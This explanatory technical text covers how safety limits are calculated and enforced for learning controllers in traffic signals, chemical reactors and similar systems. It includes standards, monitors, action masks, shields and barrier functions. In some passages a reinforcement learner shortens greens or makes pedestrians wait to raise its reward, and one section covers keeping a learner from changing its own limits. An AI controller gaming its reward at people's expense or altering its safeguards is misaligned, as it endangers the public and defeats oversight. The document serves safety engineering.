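Under the MUTCD, a controller may not vary the yellow from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. It normally may not shorten or skip the all-red either, but may lengthen it if a detector predicts that someone is about to run the light. A fire engine's request for a green can cut short a pedestrian's walk signal, but not the yellow. A learning controller under these rules could choose when to end a green, but could not shorten the yellow or, normally, the all-red that follows.

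### Minimum green and time to cross on foot

The minimum green time depends mostly on what drivers expect. If a light turns yellow almost immediately after turning green, the first driver may stop while the second is still accelerating. FHWA's archived manual gives typical minimums of 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. It also cites simulations in which delay was lowest with minimums under four seconds. A learning controller scored only on delay would therefore tend to shorten the green below the usual minimum. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal controllers, lists minimum green among the standards that cities would want guaranteed.

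The position of the detectors can raise the minimum green time. If the nearest detector is 100 feet before the stop line and there is none at the line, about four cars can wait undetected beyond it. The manual allows three seconds plus two seconds for each car, which gives 11 seconds.

Pedestrians often need a longer green than cars. The MUTCD recommends a walk signal of at least seven seconds, followed by enough time for someone who has just stepped off the kerb to cross at 3.5 feet per second. Crossing a 70-foot street takes 70/3.5 = 20 seconds, for a total of 27 seconds. Where pedestrians have no button to press, the green for traffic moving alongside them has to last that long every time, even if no car is waiting. The crossing time must end with at least two seconds of steady "don't walk" before any conflicting traffic gets a green.

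The manual adds a check for slower walkers. Someone who starts six feet behind the kerb at the beginning of the walk signal should be able to cross at 3 feet per second. On the 70-foot street, this person walks 76 feet in about 25 seconds, which is within the time given by the first calculation. On streets wider than 105 feet, the slower walker needs more time than that calculation gives, and the engineer adds the difference to the walk signal.

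### Following distance

Stopping distance also determines how closely one car may follow another. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though it can still be in one that it didn't cause.

The rule for following assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind is slow to respond and accelerates until it does, then brakes at a rate that it can be relied on to reach. The minimum gap is

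d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, a is the acceleration during that time, b is the rear car's braking and B is the front car's braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must be

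21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Making each assumption 25 percent more pessimistic shows how much the gap depends on it:

| Assumption changed | New value | Minimum gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's braking | 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 20.2 m |
| Response time | 1.25 s | 64.8 m | 8.3 m |
| Front car's braking | 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 5.0 m |
| Acceleration before braking | 2.5 m/s² | 59.5 m | 3.0 m |

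The gap depends most on how hard the rear car brakes, and the designer partly chooses what rate to assume. Many cars can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, and a designer who relied on that could reduce the gap to 26 metres. But the road may be wet, and hard braking risks a collision from behind. Assuming 4 m/s² leaves a margin for both but reduces road capacity. With cars five metres long, a lane spaced for this lower rate carries about 1,170 cars an hour, compared with 1,600 if drivers leave a two-second gap.

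The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are met. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, its 25 metres of braking distance can no longer be subtracted, and the rear car needs a gap of 81.5 metres. The rule excludes such events on the grounds that a careful driver would not normally leave room for them either.

### Distances between aircraft

An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its separation minimum allows mainly for uncertainty about its position. Where there is radar coverage, controllers usually keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, or three near airports, unless the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart in height. At very high altitudes, the vertical minimum is 2,000 feet. Aircraft behind a heavy jet need more distance because of the turbulence it leaves. Over the oceans, where there is no radar, the horizontal distances have been much larger.

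In the 1960s airlines wanted to fly closer together over the North Atlantic, and P. G. Reich of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment worked out how to estimate the danger. Reich's model treats each aircraft as a box with the length, width and height of the real one. A collision happens when two boxes overlap in all three directions at once. For aircraft that pass each other on the same route at neighbouring heights, a simplified version is

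accidents per flight hour = n × P_y × P_z,

where n is the number of passings per flight hour, P_y is the chance that the two overlap sideways as they pass, and P_z is the chance that height errors have used up the whole vertical gap.

The result needs something to be compared with. Regulators choose a target level of safety, the highest rate of fatal accidents from this cause that they will accept. When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, studied closer vertical spacing, it settled on 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours from height-keeping errors by the equipment. It assumed 2.5 passings an hour and a P_y of 0.058, so P_z could be at most

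2.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (2.5 × 0.058) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one passing in 58 million.

At the time, the vertical minimum above 29,000 feet was 2,000 feet, twice the minimum below that height. Aircraft measure height by air pressure, which changes more slowly with height in thin air, so a pressure error of one hectopascal corresponds to about 27 feet at sea level but about 110 feet at 40,000 feet. Halving the minimum would raise the number of usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to thirteen and let more jets fly at the heights where they burn least fuel.

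It would take about 1.2 billion flight hours without an accident to be 95 percent confident that a vertical separation of 1,000 feet met the safety target. From the late 1970s, researchers in several countries therefore used precise radar to compare the heights aircraft actually flew with the heights they were supposed to fly. Errors close to 1,000 feet were too rare to measure, so the researchers fitted curves to the more common small errors and extended them. This is the least certain step in the argument, because curves that fit the small errors equally well can give different estimates for the large ones.

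Regulators then required better equipment to keep the large errors rare. In normal cruising conditions, US rules limit the average altimeter error for a type of aircraft to 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations to 200 feet. The autopilot must hold the aircraft's height to within 65 feet. Ground stations and portable satellite-navigation units check real aircraft and can find a drifting altimeter before it contributes to an accident. The 1,000-foot minimum took effect over the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in US domestic airspace in 2005.

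In this model, more accurate navigation can make the same minimum distance less safe. The value of 0.058 for P_y assumes that aircraft stray sideways from their route with a standard deviation of about 550 metres. If satellite navigation reduces that to 55 metres, two aircraft on the same route overlap sideways roughly half the times they pass, and the calculated risk rises about ninefold. Pilots over the ocean are now allowed to fly up to two nautical miles to the right of the route, which restores some of the sideways spread.

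ICAO's target for total vertical collision risk is twice its target for equipment errors alone, to allow for mistakes by pilots and controllers. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet flying in opposite directions along the same airway over Brazil collided at 37,000 feet, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Accurate altimeters could not have prevented the collision, because both aircraft were holding the same altitude.

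### Physics, measurement and policy

| Calculation | Physics | Measured | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Stopping distance | Reaction, braking and approach speed | How many drivers to cover; when the law lets them enter |
| All-red | Time to travel a distance | Crossing speed and start-up delay | Whether to subtract a second |
| Crossing on foot | Time to travel a distance | Walking speed | How slow a walker to cover |
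| Following distance | Stopping distance and tyre grip | Response time and braking | How hard to rely on braking; which events to exclude |
| Aircraft height | Air pressure and aircraft size | Height errors, sideways errors and passings | Target level of safety |

A junction with cameras could measure drivers' behaviour far better than an occasional survey, and engineers could use the data to improve the figures in the third column. More data would not settle the last figure, however. FHWA's archived manual cites the then-recommended walking speed of 4 feet per second, which gives a pedestrian 20 seconds to cross an 80-foot street. The current recommendation of 3.5 feet per second gives 23 seconds. Engineers can measure how many people are still in the road when the time runs out at each speed, but someone has to decide whether protecting them is worth three more seconds of delay for everyone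 else.

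## Where is the limit placed so that the learner cannot change it?

A calculated limit protects people only if something enforces it when the controller is wrong. Chemical plants enforce limits in several places, most of them outside the computer that runs the controller. A signalled junction has fewer, and the last is a separate device in the roadside cabinet.

### Layers around a reactor

Suppose a learning controller sets the feed rate and coolant flow of a reactor that runs at 150°C, trips at 158°C and passes the point of no return at about 166°C. Four layers of protection stand between a bad decision by the controller and a burst vessel.

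The layer closest to the learner is a set of bounds on its outputs. Engineers might program the control computer to reject any feed rate above 5,000 kg an hour and to limit how fast the rate can rise. More elaborate versions, called safety filters, predict an action's effects before allowing it. These bounds are ordinary software and often run on the same machine as the learner.

The next layer is the ordinary control system, with its simple loops and alarms. An alarm at 154°C, for example, prompts an operator to act, and the operator can switch the learner off and return to PID control.

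The safety instrumented system is separate from the learner. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) illustrates one with pressure sensors, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve. On the invented reactor, the system would have its own thermometer, and at 158°C it would close the feed and start the backup cooling regardless of the learner's commands. *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), describes such measures as "built on top" of ordinary control to manage situations that ordinary control does not.

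The last layer is the relief valve, in which a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure is high enough to lift it.

| Layer | What holds the limit | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on outputs | Software around the learner | Anyone with access to the control computer |
| Ordinary control and alarms | Settings in the control system | Operators and control engineers |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate safety controller | An authorised engineer, after a review |
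| Relief valve | The compression of a spring | A technician with tools |

A learner with write access to the control computer could change the limits in the first two rows, if only through a programming mistake, but it could not change the spring. The safety controller is harder to classify because it also runs software. Plants usually let the control system read data from it but not write to it, and many safety controllers accept new programs only when someone turns a physical key. The key gives no protection if staff leave it in the programming position, as they had at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia where attackers loaded their own code into the safety controllers in 2017.

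### The conflict monitor at a junction

At a junction, the learner sends its choice to the signal controller, whose own software stores the permitted pairs of phases, the minimum green times and the clearance intervals. That software could have a fault, or a short circuit could light the wrong lamp. The conflict monitor guards against both because it measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps instead of reading the controller's commands.

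Many US monitors follow standards from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association and take their permitted combinations from a removable card. The card has a position for every pair of channels, where a channel is a group of lamps that light together. A monitor with 16 channels has

16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs.

A technician solders a short wire, called a jumper, onto the monitor's card for each pair of signals that may be green together. The monitor treats every pair without a jumper as a conflict, so a blank card forbids all combinations. If the technician forgets a jumper, the junction goes into flashing mode needlessly, which is much safer than allowing a collision. The standard eight phases have eight compatible pairs, so they need eight jumpers, and pedestrian signals need more.

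If two conflicting channels show green, yellow or walk together for about half a second, the monitor operates a relay that switches the lamps from the controller to a flasher. Drivers then see flashing red, which they treat as a stop sign, or on some main roads flashing yellow. The signals normally keep flashing until a technician resets them. Stopped drivers usually take longer than half a second to start moving on a new green, but a driver who is still rolling towards the line can enter the junction sooner.

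The monitor checks timing only roughly. Newer units respond if a yellow lasts less than about 2.7 seconds, but the calculated yellow at 45 mph is 4.3 seconds. If a learner could cut that yellow to three seconds, some drivers would have to brake hard or run the red, and the monitor would not respond. Keeping the yellow at its correct length therefore depends on the signal controller's software, and the learner must not be able to change that setting.

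The card also depends on the engineer working out the permitted pairs correctly. If the engineer's table is wrong and technicians use it to set up both the controller and the card, the monitor will not detect the error.

### Independence and common-cause failure

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. A layer must also be independent of whatever caused the upset.

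Suppose the learner and the trip share a thermometer that starts to read 10°C low. The learner responds to the false reading by raising the heat. The trip acts only when the reading reaches 158°C, but the reactor is then really at 168°C, past the point of no return. With its own thermometer, the trip would have acted when the reactor reached 158°C.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections. A power cut can cause one, and so can a technician who calibrates two sensors against the same faulty instrument. Sticky polymer can block both the pipe to a pressure sensor and the inlet of a relief valve.

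Even a small shared cause can outweigh everything else. Suppose a plant fits two trips, each of which fails one time in 100. If they are fully independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If 5 percent of each trip's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance becomes about

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006,

which is six times worse. Adding a third identical trip barely helps, because the shared part remains at 0.0005. A trip that works differently, such as one that measures pressure instead of temperature, does more good.

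Learned components can share a weakness if their training data has the same gaps. If a learner and a learned monitor both train on records that contain no cooling failures, both may misjudge the first one that occurs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and safety systems, allows a monitor to use AI. The monitor's developers then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors. The report lists ways to make learned components differ, including using separate teams, training data, sensors and hardware. A monitor written by hand avoids the shared training data, though it may still share a sensor or a design mistake with the learner.

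### Adding up the layers

Layers-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will get past every layer. The analyst starts with the frequency of an upset and multiplies it by the chance that each layer fails. Suppose a pump failure upsets the reactor's cooling once in ten years. Ordinary control and alarms fail to deal with it one time in ten, the trip fails one time in 100, and so does the relief valve. The accident rate is

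0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year,

or one accident in a million years.

If the learner runs in the ordinary control system and causes the upset, the fault that opened the feed valve may also prevent that system from closing it or raising an alarm. The analyst can then no longer count the control system as a layer of protection.

| | Pump causes the upset | Learner causes the upset |
|---|---|---|
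| Upsets a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that ordinary control and alarms fail | 0.1 | No credit |
| Chance that the trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected time between accidents | 1,000,000 years | 100,000 years |

The accident rate is ten times higher, although the equipment is the same. An alarm with its own sensor and hardware could restore some of the credit if the operator has time to respond.

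Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, an analyst may not count the ordinary control system as reducing risk by more than a factor of ten unless that system itself meets the standard. The analyst also may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That rate gives 0.088 failures over the 8,760 hours in a year, so the 0.1 in the table is close to the lowest figure the standard allows for any controller of this kind. A new learner has no operating record to support even that figure. If it caused one upset a year, perhaps by trying unfamiliar actions, the expected time between accidents would fall to 10,000 years.

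The same sum shows how much better the trip would have to be. If the company accepts no more than one accident in a million years, the chance p that the trip fails must satisfy

0.1 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.000001, so p ≤ 0.001.

The trip must therefore be ten times more reliable than before.

All these results assume that the safeguards fail independently. If polymer build-up also blocks the relief valve in one of every 100 trip failures, the chance that both fail roughly doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Because the inputs are round numbers, the results are better suited to comparing designs than to predicting accidents.

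### Safety integrity levels

Engineers express the required reliability as a safety integrity level. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels on two scales. According to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, one scale uses failures per demand and the other uses dangerous failures per hour.

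| Level | Low demand: average chance of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one, so a trip that fails one time in 100 is SIL 1, and the improved trip is SIL 2. The low-demand column applies to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the bottom of the SIL 4 band as the lowest failure target for a single system, on the grounds that relatively complex electronics cannot currently do better.

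The choice of column matters when demands become frequent. Suppose a plant tests its trip once a year, and the trip's average chance of failure is 0.01. A hidden fault lasts about six months on average before the test finds it, so faults must occur about 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. If the trip faces ten demands a year, almost every fault leads to an accident, because the next demand arrives before the next test. The accident rate therefore approaches one in 50 years (ignoring the relief valve), whereas multiplying 10 by 0.01 would give one every ten years. In continuous operation, the rate of hazardous events equals the rate of dangerous failures, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*.

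A reactor trip spends most of its life waiting, while a signal controller has to keep conflicting greens apart every second. Lundteigen counts control functions as safety functions when safety depends on them continuously, and gives railway signalling as an example. The same reasoning applies to a road junction. Suppose that a signal controller shows conflicting greens 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. A city with 1,000 junctions would then have

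5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 × 1,000 ≈ 4.4 such failures a year.

If a conflict monitor misses one in 100 of them, the city has one uncorrected conflict in about 23 years. (These failure rates are invented.)

### Standards on learned safety functions

According to Lundteigen, safety systems used electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and many engineers doubted that programmable controllers should replace them. They thought software was harder to understand and check, could hide faults for years, and was too easy to modify. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, gave developers an agreed way to address those objections.

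All three objections also apply to a trained neural network, and learning during operation raises another. A conventional program stays the same after testing unless someone edits it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the technical report warns that continued learning undermines the test evidence, because the function gradually moves away from the behaviour the developers tested.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard's software part lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended after justifying it to the assessor. The entry in the standard's table is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which does not obviously describe a network that decides when to trip a reactor.

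IEC 61511 has no separate route for learned functions. The current pack of the standard still contains the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). That edition covers safety programs written in restricted languages and refers developers who use a general programming language to the software part of IEC 61508. A learned trip would therefore be subject to the 2010 restrictions in IEC 61508.

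The most detailed treatment is the technical report itself, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered TR 5469. It is guidance and contains no binding requirements. It covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a learned trip
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, such as a fixed trip on a reactor with a learning controller
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

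Most of this section has described the fixed trip. According to the report, a robust design around the AI is better than relying only on improving the AI itself.

To judge a particular system, the report offers an example classification with two scales. One scale describes what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | No |
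| B | Used only to develop the safety system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Possible |

The other scale describes how well developers can check the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to belong to class II or III. The table has no accepted approach for class III at levels A to C, but it allows all three classes at level D.

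Under this scheme, a learned trip is possible if it belongs to class II, its developers meet the extra requirements, and it stops learning before it goes into service. The scheme can also restrict a learner that only runs the process. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learning controller that causes more trips therefore fits level C, even if it cannot change the trip's settings. To let it keep learning on the plant, engineers would have to show that it belongs at level D, which requires control of its behaviour as well as separation, so putting the safety controller on its own network is not enough.

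ISO and IEC are developing binding requirements in the TS 22440 series. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, lists the same three uses and describes the document as a companion to existing safety standards. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

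The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that series. The 2025 draft of its first part applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It gives no route for class III software, though the reliability levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft of the software part, published for comment by Britain's standards body, BSI, lists classes II and III together in its scope without explaining how to treat either. According to IEC, the hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures.

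Voting on the final text of the first part of the new IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry for the standard. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

A new edition will not by itself settle how to test a learned safety function. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the technical report, Ladkin (2024) calls this an open question for machine learning in safety-critical systems. Railway engineers are cautious. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to their software standard would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas not critical to safety.

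### European law

The EU's AI Act permits learned safety functions but places duties on those who supply and use them. As adopted in 2024, it classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

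A learned conflict monitor would clearly fall under this definition. There is a good case for excluding a learner that only chooses the next green light, with fixed clearance times and a conventional monitor still in place, because its failure should cause delay rather than a collision. That case is weaker if the junction relies on the learner to time the yellow light.

Chemical plants are not on that list, but a learned trip could still be high-risk because the Act also covers safety components of products that need an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws, including the law on pressure equipment.

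The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. For road traffic, the supplier may assess compliance itself. The system may continue to learn after sale, but a substantial change requires a new assessment unless the supplier specified it in advance and included it in the first assessment.

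These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) argued from an early draft that the Act might allow AI in industries under IEC 61508 where it had previously been forbidden. That looks too hopeful, because the Act adds legal duties without supplying the missing test methods, and a plant owner would still have to justify a learned trip against the safety standards.

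The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with limits. It covers equipment with powered moving parts, such as a compressor or a mixer, but not traffic lights. An independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before it is sold. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this requirement covers a network that its maker trains and then freezes.

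The regulation allows such a component only within limits that the manufacturer sets in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on risk assessment, similarly covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits and excludes systems designed to go beyond them.

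## How does software keep a learner's actions inside a limit?

A hot-water tank can hold 100 litres. When its inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least 3 seconds after each change. Suppose the tank contains 96 litres and a learning controller proposes to open the valve. The level is within its limit, but up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close again, so the tank may overflow.

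*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this tank to explain why software has to look ahead. The valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres, because opening it could add six litres, which would raise a level of 93 to 99. A check of only the current level would let the valve open at 96 litres, just as a check against a reactor's design limit would not detect that the reactor had passed its point of no return.

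Control engineers therefore look for an *invariant set*, a set of states from which the controller can always stay within the limits. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the controller takes action u in state x. A set S is invariant in this sense if every state x in S satisfies the limits and has at least one available action u for which f(x, u) is also in S. If the system starts in S and the controller always takes such an action, the system never leaves S.

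The tank's invariant set depends on the valve as well as the level. A level of 96 litres is in the set if the valve is closed, because the controller can leave it closed, but not if the valve has just opened. Calculating the whole set can take a lot of computation, so engineers also use methods that need only part of it.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, each green light must last between 15 and 60 seconds. With clipping, a request for 8 seconds would become 15 seconds. The software needs only the two bounds, and the calculation takes almost no time.

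Clipping is enough when the same range is safe in every state. In the polymer reactor described earlier, though, the permitted feed fell from about 5,290 kg an hour to half that when the reaction slowed. A fixed cap of 5,000 kg an hour would be safe at the faster reaction rate but almost double the safe feed at the slower one. A cap that was safe at both rates could be no higher than about 2,650 kg an hour, which would leave about half the permitted feed unused at the faster rate.

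### Action masks

An action mask suits a learner that chooses from a list of actions. Before each choice, the software sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a learner controlling a traffic signal assigns a 50 percent chance to a new phase, 30 percent to staying in the present phase and 20 percent to an all-red phase. If the mask forbids the new phase, the other two chances become 60 and 40 percent.

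Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, designed a mask for a real junction in Lemgo, a town in Germany. They tested it in a simulation of the junction, using traffic measured during a typical afternoon rush hour. The learner chooses among eight phases:

| Phase | Vehicles with a green | Pedestrian crossings with a green |
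|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | From west and east | North and south |
| 3 | From west and east | None |
| 4 | From west | None |
| 5 | From west, with priority for left turns | None |
| 6 | From north and south | West and east |
| 7 | From north and south | None |
| 8 | From north | None |

No phase gives a green light to fully conflicting movements, so the learner cannot choose one that does. It can run the phases in any order. For example, if far more traffic arrives from the west than from the east, it can run phase 4 without running phase 3 first.

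Changing from one safe phase to another can be unsafe, so the researchers drew a graph in which each phase is a point and each permitted change is an arrow. For every arrow, a function returns 1 (allowed) or 0 (forbidden) depending on which phases have run and for how long. Phase 2 must run for at least 10 seconds before phase 3 can follow, so that pedestrians have time to cross. A change from phase 3 to phase 7 must pass through phase 1, where every light stays red for more than six seconds while the junction clears. Staying in the same phase also counts as an arrow, and its function returns 0 once the phase reaches its maximum time. The mask forbids every phase that no allowed arrow leads to. Separate software turns the chosen phase into lamp colours, including yellow.

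This mask needs a table of phases and a clock, but not a traffic forecast. The signals can fall back on all-red, which is safe however many cars are waiting.

Müller and Sabatelli compared three versions of the controller. The first had no mask, so the learner could request anything, and a safety layer ignored illegal requests, usually by keeping the current phase. The second used the mask. The third added rules against behaviour that is safe but annoying, such as turning the east–west lights red and then green again without serving anyone else. They trained each version five times and ran every trained learner through ten simulations. The table gives averages for the best three learners of each version.

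| | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue in each lane | 55.0 m | 51.3 m | 53.5 m |
| Longest vehicle wait at red | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Time for a vehicle to cross the junction | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| Longest pedestrian wait | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

Two of the five learners with the safety layer got stuck on poor policies and produced queues of about 75 metres, while every learner trained with a mask kept its queues under 56 metres. This was the largest difference, and the averages don't show it. The masked learners also tended to improve sooner, probably because they had fewer actions to try. Pedestrians did worse under the plain mask. The reward weighted their waiting time at a quarter of a vehicle's, so a learner could raise its score by making them wait.

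The study compared learned controllers only with one another, so it does not show how they would perform against a well-tuned conventional signal. The researchers conclude that the mask makes a separate safety layer unnecessary, but omitting that layer leaves less protection against an error in the graph. A conflict monitor would still catch conflicting greens, but it might miss a clearance time that is too short.

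*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a mask. In its simulation of a real road with several junctions, the mask forces the learner to keep the current signal phase during the minimum green, the yellow and the clearance interval. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the simulator handles these timings and the learner has no control over them.

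A valve that can take any position has no list of actions from which software can mask the unsafe ones. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) propose scaling the learner's whole range of actions to fit within the safe range. If a valve can open from 0 to 100 percent and only 20 to 80 percent is safe, a request for 100 percent becomes 80 and a request for 75 becomes 65. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it may exclude some safe positions.

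### Shields and reachability analysis

A mask at a junction can rely on simple timing rules. The water tank needs a calculation, because the safe choice depends on what might happen over the next few seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues do the calculation in advance and call the result a shield. They build it in four steps:

1. Write the limits as rules over time, such as "the level is always below 100" and "after opening, the valve stays open for three seconds".
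2. Describe the process with a coarse model that has a finite number of states and includes everything the real process might do.
3. Treat the two as a game. At each turn the environment picks the least helpful inflow and outflow the model allows, and the controller picks an action.
4. Find the states from which the controller can avoid a breach whatever the environment does.

The shield then permits only actions that lead to one of those states. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

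A shield can sit in front of the learner and act as a mask, giving it a list of safe actions. It can also sit behind the learner and replace unsafe choices, an arrangement that works with a learner that is already trained. In both cases, the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, a breach could follow.

The coarse model takes the most work. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the effort of building a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, which restricts the method to small problems. The original design also assumes that the model covers every possible behaviour. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption for processes that involve chance. Its shield keeps the probability of a breach below a chosen level even if the transition probabilities are uncertain, as long as they lie within a known range.

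Reachability analysis applies similar reasoning to temperatures, pressures and other quantities that vary continuously. The software starts with the set of states that break a limit, then adds every state from which the worst disturbance could force the system into this set at the next step, whatever the controller did. It repeats this until no more states qualify. The remaining states form the largest invariant set, so the learner gets as much freedom as safety allows.

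The software normally does this on a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a reactor described by temperature and concentration needs 10,000 points, and a process with six variables needs a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical maximum at about six variables. A distillation column has far more, because every tray has its own temperature and composition.

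### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much room the process has left. Call it b(x). It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)).

The left side is the change in the margin over one step. On the right, α sets how much of the present margin a step may use. If that is a fixed share s, the condition becomes

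b(next) ≥ (1 − s) × b(now).

When the learner proposes an action, the filter looks for the closest action that meets this condition. If the proposal already meets it, the filter changes nothing.

Suppose a reactor has a limit of 180°C, is now at 170°C, and may use at most a fifth of its margin in one step. The margin is 10°C, so the temperature may rise by 2°C. The learner asks for enough heat to raise it by 5°C, and the reaction itself will add 1°C. The heating u must satisfy

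170 + u + 1 ≤ 172, so u ≤ 1.

The filter therefore allows 1°C of heating. If the learner keeps asking for 5°C and the reaction keeps adding 1°C, the next steps look like this:

| Step | Temperature | Margin | Permitted rise | Heating the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170.0°C | 10.0°C | 2.0°C | 1.0°C |
| 2 | 172.0°C | 8.0°C | 1.6°C | 0.6°C |
| 3 | 173.6°C | 6.4°C | 1.3°C | 0.3°C |
| 4 | 174.9°C | 5.1°C | 1.0°C | almost none |
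| 5 | 175.9°C | 4.1°C | 0.8°C | 0.2°C of cooling |

The temperature rises more slowly as the reactor nears its limit, and from the fifth step the filter has to cool the reactor. With s = 1, the first step could use the whole margin, and the filter would pass the learner's 5°C unchanged. A smaller s makes the filter act earlier and more gently.

The calculation is valid only if the cooling can always satisfy the condition. Suppose that at 178°C the reaction adds 4°C a step and full cooling removes only 3°C. The temperature then rises by at least 1°C, but the condition permits a rise of only 0.4°C, so no action satisfies it. The simple margin 180 − T is therefore not a valid barrier function, and the engineer has to find one that keeps the reactor away from such states. Finding one is hard for most nonlinear processes, and the set of states it allows may be much smaller than the largest safe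 set.

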